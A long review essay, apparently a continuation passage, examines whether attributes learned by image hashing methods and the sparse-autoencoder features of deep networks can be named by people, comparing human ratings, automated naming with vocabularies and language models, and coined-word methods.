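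Comparing only DBC and PiCoDes gives at most weak support for the trade-off. Rastegari and colleagues' 128-bit DBC codes had matched the best methods on Caltech256, while PiCoDes of the same length had not. By that comparison, DBC was more discriminative and also less meaningful. However, these accuracies come from different collections and longer codes than those Liu and colleagues used, and Liu and colleagues did not measure recognition accuracy with their own 32-bit codes.

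These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't show whether the most useful bits within one code are the ones people reject. PiCoDes could in principle get most of its accuracy from the 29% of cases in which people saw nothing consistent. The ratings already existed, so removing one bit at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy would have settled this.

### Why PiCoDes might have beaten DBC

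Liu and colleagues suggest that PiCoDes did better because it learns each attribute individually. They argue that DBC learns the whole code for each category at once, which emphasizes separating categories more than keeping single attributes meaningful.

This explanation doesn't match how the two methods work. PiCoDes updates its bits one at a time but trains them to work together, while DBC lets a picture's code differ from its category's code. Based on the training procedures alone, we would have expected DBC to follow appearance more closely than PiCoDes.

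There are at least three other possible reasons, none of which anyone has tested.

First, Liu and colleagues used the PiCoDes recipe to expand and compress the features for every method. They say PiCoDes would perform much worse without this step, but it may have suited the other methods less well.

PiCoDes may also have reproduced categories. The training objects belong to 20 categories, so a 32-bit code can include bits that mean little more than "person" or "car", and people would rightly call those bits consistent. The scene attributes came from 144 categories, too many for each to have its own bit, and there PiCoDes fell from 71% to 43%, while DBC hardly changed.

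Finally, PiCoDes can use bits that are rarely on. Spectral hashing requires every bit to be on for half the pictures, and few visible properties are that common. "Has a beak" applies to a small minority of objects, and people can probably recognize a small, specific group of positive pictures more easily.

The explanation for the hashing methods has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues say spectral hashing succeeds because it preserves local neighborhoods, and iterative quantization does less well because it relies on global information. But Gong and Lazebnik designed iterative quantization to preserve local structure. In their tests on 64,800 small pictures in 11 classes, it found pictures of the same class more accurately than spectral hashing at every code length.

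A better code can still have bits that are harder to interpret. Spectral hashing cuts along the principal directions, while iterative quantization mixes them by rotating them. If one direction is brightness and another is roughness, rotating them by 45 degrees gives "bright and rough against dark and smooth" and "bright and smooth against dark and rough". Together the new bits may describe the pictures just as well, but each is harder to put into words. This could explain the 14-point gap on the objects, though the three-point gap on the scenes is too small to need explaining.

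### What the longer paper changed

The follow-up, *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?* (in the journal *Pattern Recognition*), adds a sixth method, kernel-based supervised hashing, which also learns from labels. People found a consistent concept in its attributes 60% of the time on the objects but only 25% on the scenes. This drop resembles the one for PiCoDes and fits the idea that some bits copied the 20 object categories. The human percentages for the original five methods are identical to those in the first paper, so they don't count as a second confirmation.

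Liu and colleagues found that the calibration could fail, depending on how they divided the human labels. In one comparison on the objects, the average distance from the reference labels was 54.34 for random attributes, 18.29 for held-out human labels, and 12.52 for 16 PiCoDes attributes. By this metric, the algorithm's attributes were more meaningful than the ones people had written. The calibration failed here because adding random attributes to the human labels only increases their average distance, so it could never fall to 12.52.

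To find the cause, Liu and colleagues measured how well each of the 64 human labels could be rebuilt from the others. "Vegetation", "leaf", "sail" and "propeller" had low errors, while "metal", "3D boxy" and "occluded" had the highest. To fix this, they put the 22 labels with the highest errors permanently into the reference group. The average distance of the held-out human labels then fell to 12.09, just below the 12.65 for PiCoDes.

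The repair makes the calibration possible, but it also confirms the metric's main weakness. "Metal" is an ordinary word for a visible property, but it lies far from the other labels. If an algorithm had discovered metal before anyone labeled it, the metric would have rated it poorly.

The repair also changed the scores considerably, as the table for the objects shows. Its last column comes from another test in the follow-up, in which Liu and colleagues fitted Parikh and Grauman's nameability model to the human labels and counted the attributes it accepted.

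| Method | People | Metric, first paper | Metric, follow-up | Nameability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 0% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0% |
| Iterative quantization | 20% | 8.8 | 4.5 | 34.4% |
| Spectral hashing | 34% | 23.7 | 11.7 | 21.9% |
| DBC | 32% | 19.8 | 8.4 | 15.6% |
| Supervised hashing | 60% | — | 38.9 | 37.5% |
| PiCoDes | 71% | 81.2 | 63.3 | 56.3% |

DBC's score of 8.4 corresponds to almost eleven random attributes for every meaningful one, compared with four in the first paper, yet people's rating of it stayed at 32%. The metric therefore can't replace a count of meaningful attributes, but it ranks the methods in nearly the same order as people do. Liu and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the methods' scores and human percentages, and it explained 99% of the variation on the objects and 98% on the scenes, though with only six methods. Each collection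 also needed its own curve, since a score of 63.3 went with 71% on the objects, while 71.5 went with only 43% on the scenes.

The nameability model did less well, explaining 64% of the variation on the objects and 89% on the scenes. On both, it ranked iterative quantization above DBC and spectral hashing, contrary to people's judgments. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the model was designed to learn from repeated human feedback, but here it received one batch of labels.

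Spectral hashing scored highest on the metric for both the animals (80.7, compared with 70.5 for PiCoDes) and a new collection of videos of parties, parades and weddings (48.3, compared with 36.8). If the metric is right, a method that never uses category labels found the most meaningful attributes in half of the collections. But people didn't rate the attributes from either of these two collections, so there is no independent check on this result.

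### Rare labels and common noise

The metric may also give attributes higher scores just for being rare, since a bit that is usually off matches any rare label on most pictures. Many of the object labels, such as "sail" and "propeller", apply to few pictures, while the random attributes that represent noise are on for about half of all pictures.

The distances in the follow-up suggest a large effect, but it is hard to believe that an algorithm that never saw people's labels reproduced them so much more reliably than people did. On the objects, the one-to-one distance for random attributes is about 4,420, roughly half of the 8,999 test pictures, as expected if the distance counts disagreements. For 16 PiCoDes attributes it is 359, so they disagreed with their matching labels on only 4% of the pictures. Two of Farhadi and colleagues' workers disagreed with each other about 16% of the time when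 they labeled these same attributes.

Rarity would explain the PiCoDes score without any shared meaning. If two unrelated attributes are each on for 2% of the pictures, they differ on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, which is 353 pictures out of 8,999. A random attribute this rare would score as well as PiCoDes, and nearly as well as the held-out human labels, whose distance is 322. With 32 attributes, the number that people rated, the PiCoDes distance rises to 1,872, so rarity probably matters less there. A fairer baseline would use random attributes that are on as rarely as the human labels, to show how much of each score reflects meaning.

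## Whether people can name the features of deep networks

The codes that people rated in 2016 relied on measurements that engineers had designed, but a deep network learns its own. It passes a picture through many layers of simple computing units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number. A unit that outputs high numbers for some pictures and low numbers for others divides them much as a split does, so researchers could again ask whether people have a word for the difference.

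### From lists of concepts to choosing between pictures

In 2017, Bau and co-authors introduced Network Dissection, the first large comparison, which relied on a fixed list of concepts. It used Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had marked the pixels that belonged to each concept. As Colin and colleagues describe it, the method checked every unit of four networks against these markings and ranked the networks by how many units matched a concept. Like the metric of Liu and colleagues, it cannot detect any property that nobody has labeled.

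Later studies dropped the list and had people predict which pictures would activate a unit. In a 2021 study by Borowski and co-authors, participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. Participants don't have to describe what the pictures share, so they can choose correctly by recognizing a property they couldn't name. Zimmermann and co-authors extended the test to nine networks in 2023, with 80 units from each, and found that more capable networks were not necessarily easier to interpret.

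People can also pass this test without recognizing the property. If the weakly activating pictures and one of the two new pictures show corn, people can choose the other new picture by elimination. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32, compared with 50% for guessing.

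The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and more than 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the ranking depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 57.5% of the 40 points available above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 gained 56.9% of its 46.4, which makes the two networks about equal. Under either correction, the original three-point lead is very weak evidence that ResNet-50 ranks higher.

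### Separating features that share units

Both kinds of test looked at single units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units, so some properties share units. People may be unable to name such a unit from the pictures that activate it most, even if each property it responds to has a name.

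A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to pull the properties apart. It works like the autoencoder of Sharmanska and colleagues, except that its code is longer than its input. The input here is e, the list of numbers that a network computes for a picture or for one patch of it. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the two steps as

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

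Each entry of z is one feature. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b so that the reconstruction ê is as close to e as possible while most entries of z stay at zero, which is what "sparse" means. In the basic version, σ turns negative values into zero. A feature is on when a weighted sum of the network's numbers passes a threshold, so it is again a split, but an algorithm found it without category labels or names.

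Suppose a network has two units, and "striped" points in the direction (1, 0), "metallic" in the direction (0, 1) and "furry" in the direction (0.71, 0.71). An image patch produces the numbers (0.71, 0.71). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could rebuild them from 0.71 of "striped" and 0.71 of "metallic", or from 1 of "furry" alone. Both are exact, but the SAE is trained to use few features, so the second is preferred. The first unit is active for both "striped" and "furry", so someone who studied only that unit would see it respond to zebras, bears and teddy bears.

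The training goal still doesn't include human understanding. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that an SAE can meet all the usual conditions (many features, few active at once, and little overlap between their directions) even if its features don't match concepts people recognize.

### Asking people to point and to describe

Colin and colleagues used SAEs to compare six vision transformers, which are networks that cut a picture into patches and process the patches together. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on pictures with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on pictures with text. The SAE for ViT-S had 3,840 features and the others had 7,680 each, with at most 38 on for any patch.

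To choose features for the test, the researchers took one picture from each of 559 broad classes. For each picture and network, they picked the three features that contributed most to classifying the picture. This produced 545 to 1,305 different features per network. As in 2011, people only saw candidates already known to be useful.

For each feature, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image computed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

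A click scores higher the more active the feature is at that point. Some features are active in a small spot and others across half the picture, so a raw percentile would not be comparable between them. If p is the share of the picture with lower activity than the clicked point, and p_μ is the same share for a point of average activity, a click above the average scores

$$s=0.5+0.5\cdot\frac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu}$$

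A click on a point of exactly average activity always scores 0.5. If average activity lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th is halfway from there to the top, so it scores 0.75. A matching formula covers clicks below the average.

The descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average similarity between a description and the most active parts of the nine pictures. This score uses CLIP, also one of the six networks, which can place pictures and text in a shared space where similar content points in similar directions. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature have a plausibility of about 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, computed with a separate language program. Both scores come from about 300 features per network, with roughly three descriptions each.

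| Network | Clicks (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility differed only modestly between networks, though, from 0.063 above chance for SigLIP to 0.084 above chance for ViT-S. People's descriptions typically captured something about the features of every network. The study doesn't establish how many features people could not name, because it gives graded scores and sets no cutoff below which a feature counts as unnameable.

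Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe their high performance partly to "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. Alternatively, because ViT-S and ViT-B learned from category labels, some of their features may simply represent categories such as "dog" or "bus", which are easy to put into words. The same may be true of the bits of PiCoDes.

### Names and task performance

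The study is the most direct look so far at whether deep networks become more capable at the expense of features that people can name. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of their three measures of interpretability and how well the networks classified pictures, divided them into regions or grouped patches into objects. They call interpretability and performance "largely orthogonal".

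Six networks are too few for such a strong conclusion. With six, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 with classification accuracy, between −0.54 and −0.77 with the quality of the regions, and close to zero for grouping. A true correlation of −0.77 would be a substantial trade-off, and the data rule out a trade-off less well than they rule out a strong positive link.

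Colin and colleagues also report only comparisons between whole networks. Within a single network, the most important features could still be harder or easier to describe than the less important ones. They had an importance score for every feature, so they could have checked this.

Two other properties did go along with interpretability. One was locality, or how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture. For a heatmap x with n points, the measure is

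$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. With four points, H is 1 if all the activity is at one point, 0.59 if two points share it equally, and 0 if it is spread evenly. The correlation with plausibility was 0.99, and with clicks 0.91. This fits what Duan and colleagues had assumed about birds, that people accept a candidate more readily when it stays on one part of the animal.

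The other property was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. This agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures on one of the two datasets that had such judgments. Agreement about fine similarities, such as those between two butterflies, showed no such correlation. Engineers seem able to influence locality, since DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features and people located its features much better than DINOv2's.

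### Confident and wrong

If Colin and colleagues had relied on confidence, as Parikh and Grauman relied on obviousness, DINOv2 would have come first instead of last or second to last. Confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

Separating the measures distinguishes two kinds of failure. When people disagree and are unsure, the feature is probably ambiguous to them. When they are sure but their description doesn't fit the pictures, they have misread the feature, which would have counted as a success under the 2011 rating. Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people named confidently but inaccurately, and others they named accurately but with little confidence.

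The researchers used CLIP to judge whether descriptions were accurate, but CLIP may be bad at representing the property that someone described. They therefore scored all the descriptions again with six other programs that compare pictures and text. The networks trained on labels ranked highest every time and SigLIP ranked last, so the scores are fairly reliable for comparing networks but less reliable for judging one person's description. The clicks avoid this problem because they require no words from the participant or the scoring program.

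### Letting software choose the name

Paying people to describe thousands of features is slow, and software can now do it in bulk. If a network places pictures and text in a shared space, a program can compare the direction d of a feature with every word in a vocabulary V and pick the closest:

$$\text{name}(d)=\arg\max_{v\in V}\ \cos\big(d,\,T(v)\big)$$

Here T(v) is the position of word v, and the cosine is 1 when two directions are the same. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) used the 20,000 most frequent English words. It named one feature "asleep", and in four collections the pictures that activated this feature most showed sleeping animals of various species. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) used 98,619 words and found that the top words and top pictures matched for most features. The match can be loose, as with a feature labeled "British" that responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food but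 whose top words were mostly city names.

A language model can also write the description. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) gave GPT-4o the pictures that activated each feature most, with the active regions marked, and asked for a short phrase. They used the phrases only to help readers, not in the rest of the analysis.

Neither procedure can report that a feature has no name. Suppose a feature responds to animals facing left, and the nearest words are "profile", with a similarity of 0.21, and "horse", with 0.20. The program prints "profile". If that word is removed from the vocabulary, it prints "horse" instead. *CFM* (2026), which combined several word lists for this purpose, explicitly states the assumption that the vocabulary is rich enough.

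A low similarity doesn't always mean that a feature lacks a name, so rejecting names below some similarity is an imperfect remedy. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tried to name the features behind a classifier for blond hair. This worked much less well with an ordinary SAE than with one trained to find features shared by pictures and text. English has words for blond hair, but the ordinary SAE's features were in the wrong part of the embedding space to be compared with words.

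A similar thing happened with *LatentLens* (2026), which studied systems that feed patches of a picture to a language model. It first looked up the nearest word for each patch. In one system, that word made sense for 40% to 60% of the patches. The other patches often shared the same nearest words and tended to come from unimportant parts of the background. *LatentLens* then compared patches with words as they occur in sentences, and the finished paper's title describes the patches as "highly interpretable". So the share of patches with a usable name depended partly on the lookup method.

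### Checking the names

When every feature gets a name, the names still need to be checked. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak. Working with text rather than pictures, they had a language model propose a name for each dimension, then audited whether the examples supported it. In a separate test, they switched off the dimensions that contributed most to a prediction, to see whether it changed more than when they switched off random ones. A dimension can pass the second test and fail the first, so it can be useful without having a good name. Ranjbar and colleagues accept that some dimensions may have no clean human name.

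Chiaburu and colleagues test a name by using it to make predictions. Their procedure for one feature is:

1. Divide the pictures into a grid and have a program write a caption for each cell.
2. Show a language model the captions from five strongly activating pictures, along with how active the feature is in each cell, and ask what the active cells have in common.
3. Give that explanation to a language model with captions from five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in each cell.
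4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

They checked the score in a study with people, then compared it with standard measures for SAEs, such as how many features are active at once or how similar the pictures that activate a feature most are. Those measures didn't correlate with the score or with one another, so doing well on them doesn't guarantee that an SAE has features people can explain.

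Their score restores something like the "unnameable" label for a feature whose explanation predicts nothing. But both language models are given only captions. If no caption mentions which way an animal is facing, the left-facing feature will score badly, although a person looking at the pictures might name it at once. And because half the pictures in step 3 are random, an explanation can be too broad and still score well. "Bird" would score fairly well for a feature that responds only to red-headed birds, unless the collection contains only birds.

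*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing features with labels that people had already given. Its method resembles the 2016 metric but fixes several of its faults. It measures the match between a feature and a label with the F₁ score, which is twice the number of pictures where both are on, divided by the number where the feature is on plus the number where the label is on. A feature that is always off scores 0, so it can't be mistaken for a match to a rare label. To correct for chance matches, the method subtracts the score of an SAE with random weights.

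They also allow several features to share one label. If ten birds have stripes, and one feature responds to five of them and a second feature to the other five, each scores only 0.67 alone, but together they score 1. A person shown only one of these features might call it "striped" or might struggle to say why the other striped birds are missing.

A high F₁ score can come from a coincidence in the pictures, like the one that made "wheel" and "metal" hard to separate in 2009. Klotz and colleagues therefore built pairs of artificial pictures that differ in one property, such as a bird's belly changed from solid to striped. After that change, the features matched to "striped" should turn on and those matched to "solid" should turn off. Of the tests they evaluated, only these two reliably distinguished a trained SAE from an untrained one. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond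 less reliably to the changes. A larger set of features is more likely to include one that fits a word by chance.

Some researchers leave the naming to people. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, use SAEs to divide a known concept into finer ones, so that "contains vegetables" might yield onions and carrots. Experts then look at the training pictures that activate each new concept and decide what it means, with the parent concept narrowing down the possible names.

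### Choosing the names first

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reversed the order, as Maji and Shakhnarovich had done with birds. For each category, a language model proposes 25 visible properties, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. CLIP then estimates how well each phrase fits each location in the pictures, which gives a table S with a column for every phrase. If A holds the network's own numbers at those locations, the method looks for the matrix W that minimizes

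$$\tfrac12\lVert A-SW^{\top}\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{with}\quad W\ge 0$$

Each column of W describes how the network represents one named property. Ordinary discovery methods learn both S and W, so their factors have no names.

This set-up allows a comparison between named and unnamed dimensions of the same classifier. The attribute researchers never published such a comparison. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers when the most important factors are restored, and the deletion score measures how much it worsens when they are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures.

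| Method | Factors | Insertion, objects | Deletion, objects | Insertion, scenes | Deletion, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | Named | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | Unnamed | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | Unnamed | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | Unnamed | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The named factors were best on insertion, and FACE was best on deletion by about four points. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE fits its factors to the classifier's output, so it can pick up any direction that affects the decision. Perhaps a few of those directions have no word, so a list of phrases misses them. But the gap could also come from FACE's different training, and the other two unnamed methods did worse than the named one on every score. When Akash and colleagues let their own method learn S freely, without words, its deletion score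 fell sharply. On this evidence, requiring names barely worsens the explanation of a deep classifier, and may even help to find the directions that affect its decisions.

### Coining new words

People could invent a word for a feature that has none, which would help if they could learn the concept it represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a concept as any coherent, reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not it has a natural human description. It adds that researchers have mostly studied the concepts people readily understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the rest into concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation and "alien" concepts that can't be translated. It conjectures that few alien concepts are vital to what a network does.

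In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for coining new words, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their reasons is that familiar words can mislead. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People may assume from the name that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind them to check where it differs.

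Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that better models might come to share all our concepts, but they expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can cover whatever a single word can't. They largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy, and that nobody could say "houseboat" if they had to describe a house every time. On this view, "unnameable" usually just means "without a short name yet".

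Their method adds a word w to a language model's vocabulary and trains only E_w, the list of numbers that represents the word, while the rest of the model stays fixed:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

Each training example has a prompt x that contains the new word, an answer y_c that fits the intended meaning and an answer y_r that doesn't. The loss 𝓛 is low when the model favors y_c. In one experiment, the new word stood for variety. Without it, the model nearly always guessed 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, and had only about a 20% chance of finding a given number even in 100 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

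Variety, however, is a human concept that already has a name. Only one of the three experiments tried to teach people a concept from the model. The researchers trained a word on answers that the model had rated highly, then asked for answers that were extremely good or extremely "not good" in that sense. The model's average ratings of the results were 3.8 and 3.2, respectively. The "not good" answers were often refusals, which hints at what the model rates as bad, but the experiment didn't test whether people had learned the concept. Better evidence on that point comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Schut and co-authors, who extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

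### What the new words turned out to mean

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and asked models to explain the words in English. They then replaced each new word in the prompt with the model's explanation to see whether it had the same effect. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in the answers, a full written explanation 83%, and the best single synonym 39%.

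Some synonyms worked without making sense to people. For a word that meant "answer in a single sentence", the model gave the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened a different model's answers. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It isn't a name by the attribute researchers' standards, because nobody reading it would know what it referred to.

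A new word may add nothing when a concept already has an ordinary description. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions. For short answers, the new word achieved 95.5% of the intended change and instructions achieved 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the new word achieved 69.2% and instructions achieved 85.7%. Using both new words at once reduced the figure for child-suitable answers to 23.4%. *Concept Tokens* (2026) learns its new words from written definitions alone, so they can only stand for things that someone has already described in English.

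New words may be more useful for checking old names. The post *We're talking past our models* examines a direction inside a language model that researchers had labeled "evil" because adding it to the model's computations produces evil-sounding answers. The post trained a new word on those answers and asked the model what the word meant. The explanations were mostly about existential dread. Answers that were full of dread but not evil also lined up strongly with the direction, although a judging program gave them an average of 18.71 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92.89 for the original answers. A direction labeled "sycophancy" turned out to be closer to warmth.

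Readers of the post reasonably objected that the answers used to find the direction sounded like a theatrical villain, so gloom was in the data from the start, and the new word may also have picked up other accidental features. If so, "evil" was still the wrong name for the direction.

Most of this work concerns text, but *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes teaching arbitrary names for shapes to models that handle both images and language. The names were random strings, first names such as "Mary", or unrelated nouns such as "cup". Afterward, a simple classifier could identify the shapes more accurately from the models' internal numbers, so even arbitrary names improved how the models represented the shapes. The reverse experiment would teach people a made-up word for one of a network's visual features and ask them to apply it to new pictures. There is some reason to think this would often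 work, since most of Zettersten and Lupyan's participants learned to sort circles by colors they had no ready name for.
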